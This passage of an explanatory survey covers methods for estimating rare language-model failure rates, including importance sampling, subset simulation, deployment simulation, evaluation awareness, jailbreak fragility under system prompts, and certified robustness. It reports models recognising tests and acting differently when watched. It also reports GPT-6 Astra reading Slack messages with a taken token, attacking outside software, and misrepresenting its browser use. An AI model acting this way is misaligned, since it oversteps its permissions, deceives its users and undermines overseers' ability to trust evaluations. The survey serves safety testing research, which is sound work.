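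Yang and colleagues tested this method on more than 300 events with known rates, some as low as 1 in a billion, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with rates below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true rate. They warn that well-behaved weights in a sample cannot show that the altered model covers failures it has not yet produced.

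### Extrapolating back from an unsafe version

Developers often have copies of a model from before and after safety training, and comparing them provides another way to make failures common. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, calculate how the training changed the probability of each next token, then reverse that change and continue well past the original model. They measure how far they have gone with a number α, which is −1 for the safety-trained model, 0 for the original and positive for versions less safe than either.

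In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its timing. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers contained the insecure comparison. To get back to the original model, they assume that the logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line with α. They don't need a second measurement to find the slope, because the token probabilities show how quickly each sampled failure becomes more likely as α rises. The average over the failures is the slope. If it were 2, the failure rate at α = 0 would be

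(124/1,024) · e^(−2 × 4.5) ≈ 0.000015,

or about 1 in 67,000.

Of 41 straight-line estimates on code-writing tasks, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, at rates down to a few in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same answers. In one case with no overlap between the insecure programs in the direct count and those in the altered model's sample, importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was only 31% too high. In another case with no overlap, a single heavily weighted failure made the importance-sampling estimate 11 times too high. When the overlap was nearly complete, importance sampling was usually more accurate than the straight-line method, often to within a few per cent.

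The researchers could measure the overlap only because they had already counted the failures directly, and a tester who needs the estimate has no such count. A large disagreement between the two estimates would still be a useful warning. The straight line can also give wrong estimates. On the longer coding tasks, one was eight times too low and another was five times too high.

### Reaching severe failures in steps

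Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied it to prompts. It needs only the model's answers, but it also needs a score for how severe each answer is. With 200 prompts per level, it works as follows:

1. Draw 200 random prompts, score the answers and keep the 20 most severe. The lowest score among them becomes a threshold that about a tenth of random prompts reach.
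2. Make small random changes to the 20 prompts to build a new set of 200, rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold. A further rule for accepting changes keeps the set representative of all prompts above the threshold.
3. Keep the 20 most severe prompts in the new set, raise the threshold to match, and repeat.
4. Stop when a sizeable share of the current set are failures, and multiply the shares together.

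Suppose the procedure passes through five levels, each reached by a tenth of the previous set, and 30% of the last set are failures. The estimated failure rate is

0.1⁵ × 0.3 = 0.000003,

or 3 in a million. Six sets of 200 take about 1,200 queries. Direct sampling would need about a million to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure.

The estimate is rough. If the prompts in each set were independent, its standard error would be about 49% of the rate, compared with 58% for a direct count from a million prompts. In practice the standard error would be larger, because the later prompts are altered copies of a few earlier ones.

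The procedure can use so few prompts only if severe prompts have moderately severe neighbours. Suppose that another 10 prompts in a million are isolated failures surrounded by harmless prompts, so the true rate is 13 in a million. The first 200 prompts will almost certainly include none of the isolated failures, and the later sets are made by slightly changing prompts that already score badly, which are not near the isolated failures. The procedure will usually find the same connected failures as before and still report about 3 in a million.

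Yang and colleagues found this weakness in a related method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). That paper uses the method to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. The method repeatedly rewrites the end of a story and favours changes that make it harder to read. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with known rates, it never produced any rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to its reliance on local changes, which rarely reach isolated groups of answers.

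Eshra and colleagues estimated how often random strings of about 40 tokens make a model write at least 20,000 tokens or repeat itself endlessly. For one test of Qwen3-14B, the thresholds were answers of 440 and then 645 tokens. About a third of the prompts in the last set drew answers of 20,000 tokens or more, which gives an estimated rate of 0.33%. Starting from prompts that drew moderately long answers was therefore a good way to find prompts that drew extremely long ones. It is less clear that starting from prompts that draw mildly rude answers would help find prompts that draw instructions for making a poison.

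Their abstract reports estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, but in those cases at least a tenth of the prompts failed, so the researchers counted the failures directly. Even the lowest rate in their main results, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, was about 1 in 4,300. They compared the method with direct sampling in four cases, and its averages over five runs agreed with the direct counts in all four. They make no claim about its accuracy at much lower rates.

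Parulekar and Liu applied the same stepwise idea to internal states instead of prompts. They scored each state by how far the target token fell short of being the model's top choice, so every state had a useful score. Their estimates were less biased than those from Wu and Hilton's recombination method, but the errors varied more between tokens. When the inputs were hexadecimal text, the estimates for some tokens were far too low because the method's assumed distribution of internal states did not match the real one.

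### How faithfully samplers reproduce rare behaviour

The ideal sampler for importance sampling would produce the rare behaviour often and in the same forms as the original model. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how close existing methods come to this. They drew 50 million short answers to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and searched the billion answers for simple features such as swearing or Chinese characters. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour with rates between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10.

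No method produced the right kinds of answers with little compute. Instructing the model to show the behaviour, or steering its internal activity towards it, took little compute but produced the wrong kinds of answers, and going beyond about 100,000 runs of the model barely helped. Training the model on genuine examples worked better after about a million runs, but finding those examples takes the same large sample that the method is supposed to avoid.

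One task was to generate answers containing a swear word to a question about what "get sandbagged" means. The model swears in about 1 in 18,000 of its answers to this question. The trained sampler gave plausible definitions that contained a swear word, but it took 3.7 million runs to build. Sampling the model directly that many times would have found about 200 genuine examples, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 7%. The best instruction took only 19,000 runs, but it produced abuse unrelated to the question. The KL divergence, a measure of mismatch, between its answers and the genuine ones was about 25, compared with 3 for the trained sampler. Importance sampling needs roughly e^D examples to correct a KL divergence of D, which is about 20 examples for the trained sampler and more than 70 billion for the instruction.

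Xun and colleagues mainly scored the samplers rather than the failure rates estimated with them, although the more faithful samplers also gave more accurate rates. They told each method only whether an answer showed the behaviour, which excludes methods that need a graded score, such as subset simulation. They defend this choice by arguing that most serious failures, such as an agent trying to hack a website, have no natural halfway point.

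### Where the estimates have been checked

Researchers can check an estimate directly only when they can run enough samples to count the failures, so the lowest verified rates come from small models and simple events.

| Method | Regularity it assumes | What researchers checked it against |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from the highest failure probabilities (Jones and colleagues) | The worst prompts in deployment continue the trend of the worst in the test | The worst of up to 90,000 prompts from the same generator, on 2024 Claude models |
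| Importance sampling with adjusted weights (Yang and colleagues) | The altered model covers every important way of failing | Rates down to 1 in a billion, for precisely defined events in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters |
| Extrapolation from an unsafe version (Reichherzer and colleagues) | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line | Rates down to a few in 100,000, for insecure code from one 8-billion-parameter model |
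| Subset simulation on prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Severe prompts have moderately severe neighbours | Direct counts in four cases of overlong or repetitive answers |
| Stepwise sampling of internal states (Parulekar and Liu) | A fitted distribution matches the model's real internal states | Rates down to 1 in a billion, for single tokens in models of up to four layers |

At the bottom of this range, even the reference rates can be imprecise, because an event with a rate of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in Wu and Hilton's 4 billion inputs.

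None of these checks covers a harmful behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100 million in a large current model that receives varied prompts. Accuracy at 1 in 100,000 is limited evidence of accuracy at that lower rate, because a different kind of failure may dominate once the more common kinds are gone. The methods also require the failure to be described in advance, as a score, a stand-in or a judge.

A developer can combine such an estimate with a random sample that contains no failures, but the sample still sets the upper bound on the overall failure rate. Suppose importance sampling puts the rate of one kind of harmful answer at 1 in 100 million, and 10,000 random prompts have produced no failures of any kind. The estimate is a reason to worry less about that kind of answer, but failures that the altered model never produced could still occur at a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000.

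## Whether the test inputs cover the inputs of deployment

A clean sample bounds the failure rate only on the test distribution, while developers usually care about the deployment distribution.

Suppose a model fails on every prompt in one region of the input space, such as requests in a certain language, and on no others. The chance that a prompt falls in this region is 1 in 10,000 in testing and 1 in 10 in deployment. The chance that 10,000 random test prompts all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A tester who sees no failures can correctly report, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in testing is below 3 in 10,000. If the public sends 10 million prompts, the model will fail on about a million of them.

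Kaur points out that the inputs that cause failures could have a probability arbitrarily close to zero in testing and arbitrarily close to one in deployment. Finding no failures in testing therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment unless the tester assumes some relation between the two input distributions. Srivastava's theorem on triggers that are rare in testing extends this to every method of estimation.

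### What can link testing to use

One possible assumption is that no prompt is more than R times as likely in use as in testing. Adding up the probabilities of all the failing prompts then gives

failure rate in use ≤ R × failure rate in testing.

In the example, R must be at least 0.1/0.0001, or 1,000. This raises the tester's bound from 3 in 10,000 to 30%, which is correct but useless. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take 3 million prompts without a failure.

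If some prompts appear in use but never in testing, no finite R exists. The tester can handle those prompts separately by adding their total probability to the bound. For example, if 2% of real conversations are of a kind the test leaves out, the bound can't fall below 2%, however many tests find no failures.

Smoothness also links test results to deployment. If the badness score has a Lipschitz constant L, and moving the test prompts an average distance of W would turn them into the real ones, then the average score in use can exceed the average in testing by at most L × W. For example, if L is 5, W is 0.04 and the average score in testing is 0.01, the average in use is at most 0.21. Since a failure scores at least 0.5, up to 42% of real prompts could still fail. Smoothness therefore helps only if the test prompts are very close to the real ones or the score changes very slowly.

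### How far benchmarks are from ordinary prompts

Kaur compared two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a word-based similarity measure, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real prompts. With embeddings, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real prompts, so Kaur concludes that testing on both does not approximate real use.

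However, the comparison covers only ordinary prompts. Real traffic also includes deliberate attacks, and a benchmark of harmful requests could be close to those attacks, as its designers intend, even if it is far from ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

Average similarity also can't be used as R in the inequality. Prompts in a benchmark about harmful requests naturally resemble one another, while people ask chatbots about so many subjects that two real prompts probably have little in common either. The gap is a good reason to doubt that a clean benchmark result carries over to ordinary use, but it can't be used to estimate how wrong the result might be.

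### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has users can test a new model on their conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of conversations with the previous model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real traffic to see how well the earlier results predicted the model's behaviour.

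OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests this method, Deployment Simulation, on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median error in the forecast rates was a factor of 1.5. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, got 7 of the 13 right.

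Some errors were much larger. The method predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the method did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it did do better in the categories that changed most. The team also improved the simulation and revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the outcomes.

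Williams and colleagues separated the errors caused by using old conversations from those caused by imperfect simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the change in what users asked between the two models mattered fairly little for these 20 rates. It may matter more when a model gains new abilities and people start to use it differently.

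The team also replayed 100,000 older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These were still informative, with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Because WildChat is public, outside researchers could use the method too, though less accurately.

The method cannot show much about very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. The threshold for ruling out new kinds of misbehaviour is higher. Williams and colleagues put it at roughly 1 in 35,000 with about 700,000 conversations, because they assume their auditing is certain to notice a new behaviour only if it appears at least ten times.

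Methods that can estimate lower rates of a behaviour may have to stop sampling from the real distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues used subset simulation, with prompts generated from the token embeddings of a separate language model. They caution that the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

A model that passes tests in one setting can still fail in another, as GPT-6 Astra did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model never attacked the off-limits services that testers had planted in a set of unusually hard hacking challenges. But when OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies for severe misbehaviour. In one, Astra took a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking. OpenAI warns that even the replayed tasks do not directly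 measure safety outside the company, where people use the model differently.

### The same prompt in a different context

The input to a deployed model includes the user's latest message, the earlier conversation, and usually a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service). Chouldechova and colleagues count the system prompt among the settings that affect an attack's success rate.

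Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, measured how much the system prompt can change an attack's success rate. They prepared attacks on seven open models that had no special system prompt, then sent the same attack text with a harmless description of a personality in the system prompt. On Llama-2-7B, one attack succeeded on 1 of 50 harmful requests without the description and on 29 of 50 when the system prompt described a conscientious personality. A description could also lower the success rate. One of the personalities reduced a different attack's success on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personalities raised the success rate.

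Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. One attack normally succeeded 14% of the time on Llama-2-13B. Telling the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised the rate to 64%, and telling it to act as a performance engineer lowered it to 4%. These effects would be hard to guess from the instructions, and the same personality could raise one attack's success rate without affecting another's.

These models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave more consistently. The tested models refused every harmful request under all the personalities when there was no attack. Park and colleagues also did not vary the earlier conversation, which can affect a model's behavior. Gemma 3 27B, for example, showed apparent distress after several turns.

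A tester who sends 10,000 prompts under one system prompt has only one observation of how system prompts affect the model. The rule of three still bounds the failure rate under that system prompt, but not under others. Deployment Simulation reduces this problem by keeping the real context of each conversation, but the ChatGPT study left out traffic from outside developers, who write system prompts for their own products.

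### Coverage inside the model

Another way to judge a test is by how much of the model it exercises. Software engineers measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing, because an error in a line that never runs goes unnoticed. Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs nearly all the code and the behaviour depends on learned weights.

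In 2017 Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed measuring how thorough a set of tests is by its neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose activity exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. This measure required no data from deployment, and programs that generate tests automatically could use it as a target.

Later studies cast doubt on the connection between neuron coverage and failures. Li, Ma and colleagues argued in 2019 that tools designed to raise coverage found errors because they searched adversarially, and that the coverage itself contributed little. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues generated images that increased neuron coverage and found that these exposed fewer errors and looked less natural.

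The measure counts neurons separately, but a failure may depend on a combination of them. If one test activates neuron A and another activates neuron B, both count as covered, even if the model fails only when A and B are active together. Language models also reach high coverage too easily. If a neuron has a 1% chance of being active on each token, independently of the other tokens, the chance that it stays inactive throughout 1,000 tokens (a page or two of text) is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

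Safety tests of language models appear to have no standard measure of internal coverage. Testers can instead measure input coverage, as Munshi and colleagues did with their grid, or replay real conversations.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in each. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100 prompts it classifies as real and on none it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of test prompts and 5% of real prompts as tests, it will fail on 1 in 10,000 test prompts and about 1 in 105 real ones.

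Models can already distinguish standard tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It answered yes for 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from standard tests, depending on the type, and for 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It answered yes for 5.1% of conversations from Deployment Simulation, which replays real prompts, so replaying them removed nearly all of those clues.

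*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cautions that asking a model afterwards does not reveal whether it recognised the test while answering. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025) found that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because of this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Testers who rely on written reasoning can miss some cases, since Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model does not always put such awareness into words.

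A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Researchers measure the effect of recognition by suppressing it and checking whether the model behaves worse. OpenAI and Apollo did this in 2025 and found that misbehaviour reliably increased, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026). *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar result from Anthropic, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some tests that gave it an opportunity to do so.

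Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing this awareness did not increase self-preserving answers in either of the two models tested.

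Both kinds of result are hard to interpret. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been more cautious during tests, or that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it spots misuse. In the second case, suppression would remove a safeguard that also works in real use. Results that show no effect have a different weakness, because Anthropic found that its method reduced the awareness Claude put into words much more than the awareness it left unstated.

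A model that recognizes a test can also behave worse than it would in deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 samples, Astra took malicious actions such as attacking outside software projects. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the test overstates how dangerous it is in deployment.

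The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but newer models may notice smaller flaws in them. In the replay of employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Realistic tests may be impossible for some dangers. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models, so the task alone can make a model suspect a test.

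## How the model's architecture changes the inference

Red-teaming that finds no failures gives direct evidence only about the inputs tried, even when they match those seen in deployment. What a tester can infer about other inputs depends on how the system produces its answers. For a neural network, that means its architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and learned weights.

### Ten thousand clean tests on four systems

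Suppose a tester runs 10,000 different inputs through each of four simple systems and finds no failures.

In a lookup table of a million independent answers, a safe entry provides no information about its neighbours. If testers check a random 1% of the entries and find no bad ones, the table could still plausibly contain about 300, since a table with that many would pass about 5% of the time.

A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort each input into one of, say, 500 leaves, each with one fixed answer. If a harmful answer is harmful whatever the input was, a tester who knows the leaves needs only 500 tests, one per leaf. But a tester who doesn't know the tree and draws 10,000 inputs at random has a 99% chance of missing a leaf that only one input in a million reaches.

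A linear score is a constant plus a weighted sum of d coordinates. It has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 suitable queries determine it completely, such as the zero input and the d inputs with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. If every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible score is the constant plus all the positive weights, so the tester can calculate whether any input fails without trying the worst one. This works only if the tester sees the score itself. A tester who sees only a pass or fail for each input would have to try all 2^d corners of the space, and 10,000 tests are enough for at most 13 coordinates.

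If a program takes a 64-bit number and misbehaves only on one secret value, the chance that 10,000 tests include that value is about 5 in 10 quadrillion.

| System | Chance that the tests reveal a single fault | What the clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with a million independent entries | 1% | If the entries were random, fewer than about 300 are bad (95% confidence) |
| Decision tree with 500 known leaves | 100%, after 500 tests | No failures exist |
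| Linear score in up to 9,999 dimensions, with the score visible | 100%, after d + 1 tests | The tester knows the score everywhere and can calculate whether any input fails |
| Program with one hidden equality check | 0.00000000000005% | If the inputs were random, the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 (95% confidence) |

A language model does not fit neatly into any row, because it can memorise individual examples, as a lookup table does, and someone can train it to respond to a password, as the program does.

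Some networks resemble the linear score over short distances. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) reports this in trained networks made of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. A tester can then estimate the distance to a failure from the slope. If an input has a badness score of 0.1 and the score rises by 0.8 per unit of distance in the steepest direction, the score should reach the threshold of 0.5 at a distance of about 0.5. This estimate takes one calculation instead of a search, but it is reliable only if the slope stays nearly constant over that distance.

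### A network whose coefficients reveal its failures

Gilmer and colleagues trained a second, simpler kind of network on their task of telling apart two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Its hidden units square their inputs, so they called it the quadratic network. After a rotation of the coordinates, its score is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where the z's are the rotated coordinates and the α's are learned coefficients. The network assigns a point to the outer sphere if the score is positive and to the inner sphere otherwise.

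The point where the inner sphere meets the first axis has a first coordinate of 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its score is α₁ − 1, and the network misclassifies it if α₁ is above 1. The matching point on the outer sphere scores 1.69α₁ − 1 and is misclassified if α₁ is below 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The same holds for every axis. If all 500 coefficients lie between these two limits, the network can't misclassify any point on either sphere, because the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients multiplied by the squared radius. Checking the 500 coefficients is therefore enough to determine whether any failures exist.

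When the network was trained on 50 million points, all 500 of its coefficients were in range. When it was trained on only a million points, it still made no errors on 20 million new points, but 325 of the coefficients were out of range. That count comes from the paper's main text, which also gives an estimated failure rate of about 10⁻²⁰. A figure caption instead gives 394 wrong coefficients and a rate of 10⁻¹¹.

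An extreme example shows why errors can be rare even when many coefficients are wrong. Suppose 250 coefficients are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.5, so all of them are wrong. A point on the inner sphere fails only if more than five-sixths of its squared length lies along the axes with the larger coefficient. For a random point, this share is close to one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Fewer than 1 random point in 10³⁰ fails, because the errors in the coefficients almost always cancel out.

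No feasible random sample would reveal these failures, but a tester who can see the scores could find them without reading the weights. The score is a quadratic function with 125,251 unknown coefficients, so 125,251 suitable queries are enough to determine it. That number is more than 10,000, but far fewer than the 20 million random tests that found nothing.

A tester who knows the architecture can also sometimes prove that failures exist. Gilmer and colleagues trained a version with 1,000 hidden units on spheres in 2,000 dimensions. It had too few units to respond to every direction, so at least 1,000 of its coefficients had to be zero, which meant it had to fail somewhere on the outer sphere. Its estimated failure rates were only about 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. Even after millions of clean tests, a tester who knew the number of units could be certain that this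 network had failures.

### Building smoothness into the system

Few networks are simple enough to check this way. A developer can instead change the system so that a smoothness bound holds whatever the network inside it does. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) does this for image classifiers. The system it describes makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

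If the noise has standard deviation σ for each pixel value, and the classifier gives the winning label to at least a share p of noisy copies, then no change to the image smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority label. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula for the distance to a flat boundary, but for the majority vote it holds for a boundary of any shape. If an adversary moves the image in some direction, the classifier that loses its majority soonest is the one whose other labels all lie as far as possible in that direction, behind a flat boundary. Even this classifier keeps its majority until the image reaches the boundary, at distance R.

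Suppose 10,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.001^(1/10,000), or 0.99931, which gives a certified radius R of 3.2σ. If σ is 0.5, no change smaller than 1.6 can alter the vote. A change of size 1 could alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels each, out of 255. Certifying a radius of 4σ would take more than 200,000 copies, even if they all got the same label.

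The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the classifier inside it, which might still mislabel an image 0.01 away. The developer must therefore deploy the whole voting system for the guarantee to hold. Each certificate also covers only the area around one image, so it cannot show that the system is safe everywhere.

Certificates have become stronger since 2019 but still leave many images uncovered. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label at a radius of 1 for 37% of the images they tested. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 52.4% for a newer system that removes much of the noise before classifying. That system used 10,000 copies and a noise level, σ, of 0.5, which limited its radius to 1.6, so it certified nothing at a radius of 2. Raising σ to 1 let it certify 24.0% of images at a radius of 2 but lowered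 the figure at a radius of 1 to 37.4%. Sun and colleagues' method chooses the noise level separately for each image and certified 48.0% at a radius of 1 and 17.0% at a radius of 2.

Another approach limits how sharply the network's output can change when its input changes. Multiplying the Lipschitz bounds of the layers gives a bound for the whole network, but this product can grow very quickly. For example, 32 layers with a bound of 1.2 each give a network bound of about 342. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by giving every layer a bound of 1. Its largest network, with 2 billion parameters, certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1. These certificates hold with certainty and need no noisy copies, but they cover far fewer images than smoothing does at that radius. The network also leaves out attention, the central operation in most language models, because attention's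 Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

### Smoothing for prompts

Adding a little noise to a word has no clear meaning, so smoothing needs another kind of randomness for text. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hide a random selection of a prompt's tokens, have the model judge whether the remainder is harmful, and take a majority vote over many such selections. The certified radius is then measured in altered tokens.

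Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each vote uses 10 of them. If an attacker replaces 6 tokens, about 52% of the votes will include none of the replacements, so a verdict that originally won at least 99% of the votes will keep a majority. With 7 replacements, only 47% of the votes are unaffected and the guarantee fails. If each vote used 50 tokens, a single replacement would appear in half of them, and no radius could be certified. The model must therefore judge prompts from small fragments, which Cheng and colleagues train it to do.

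The condition printed in their paper is looser than this argument supports. With the same numbers, it would certify up to 35 replacements, although 99% of the votes would then include at least one. Their certified radii therefore appear too large. Their measured results, including a drop from 84.2% to 1.2% in the success rate of one kind of attack on Llama-3, do not depend on the certificate.

The certificate for SmoothLLM relies on Robey and colleagues' simplified model, in which an attack always fails once k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that attack success declines gradually, so this assumption rarely holds in practice. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates that a certificate usually takes tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for large models.

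### How sharply transformers can respond

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token, attention averages over the tokens in the prompt, giving more weight to those that match it well. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

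A simplified case shows the problem. Let each token be a single number, with many tokens at s, equally many at −s and one at zero. The token at zero gives the others equal weight, so its output is zero. If its value rises to h, the weights shift towards the positive tokens and its output becomes roughly

s · tanh(hs).

With h at 0.01, the output is about 1 when s is 10 and about 76 when s is 100. The response gets steeper without limit as s grows, so no single L is large enough for every input.

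This does not show that real transformers behave erratically, because attention has a Lipschitz constant when its inputs stay within a fixed range. However, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention with a finite constant for inputs of any size, but its bound still grows with sequence length.

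If the distance between prompts is measured in edits, L = 1 is always valid, because two different prompts are at least one edit apart and their badness scores differ by at most 1. But with L = 1, a prompt that scores 0.1 shows only that inputs within 0.4 edits are safe, and the only such input is the prompt itself. A tester needs a much smaller L, which the transformer architecture does not guarantee.

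Trained transformers tend to be smooth on average. Researchers usually study this with strings of zeros and ones, and measure a function's average sensitivity, which is the number of single-symbol changes that would alter its output, averaged over all strings. A function that reports whether the number of ones is odd has an average sensitivity of 20 on strings of 20 symbols, because every change flips the answer.

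*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, to fit random labels perfectly. The transformers consistently learned less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) offers an explanation. Transformers can represent highly sensitive functions, but on long inputs, tiny changes to the weights usually make the function much less sensitive, so training is unlikely to settle on a highly sensitive one.

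*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers are biased towards low sensitivity and finds that the bias persists after training. The theory also predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn to report the first symbol of a string, but they do learn this at practical lengths.

This evidence makes some scattered failure sets less plausible, such as a hash-like rule that makes half of all inputs fail. But a preference for low sensitivity is compatible with a rare trigger, such as a hidden password. Suppose exactly one of the 1,048,576 binary strings of 20 symbols causes a failure. Changing any one of its 20 symbols alters the outcome, and each of the 20 strings that differ from it by one symbol has one such change. The average sensitivity is therefore 40/1,048,576, or about 0.00004, which is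 the lowest possible for any function whose output ever changes.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity has drawbacks and proposes measuring stability under noise instead, but random noise would almost never produce a single failing string either. Averages can also hide larger effects on ordinary tasks. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites several studies in which small changes to a reasoning problem caused large changes in how well models solved it.

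### Routing between experts

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. In each layer, a router scores a set of sub-networks, called experts, for every token, and only the few with the highest scores process it. If two experts score 0.501 and 0.499, a tiny change to the input can reverse their order and change which sub-network computes the output. The layer's output can therefore change abruptly even if every expert is smooth.

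Coverage also becomes harder. If a layer has 64 experts and uses 6 for each token, about 75 million combinations are possible. Ten thousand test prompts of 500 tokens produce only 5 million selections per layer, so most combinations remain untested, although many of them may never occur in use.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *CertMoE* that changes to the input altered the selected experts for more than half of the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models. They also tested certificates from existing smoothing methods on film-review classification. For more than 30% of these certificates, standard attacks changed the output within the certified distance. Their own method also certifies that the router will choose from a fixed pool of experts, and it reduced the share of violated certificates to zero in some tests.

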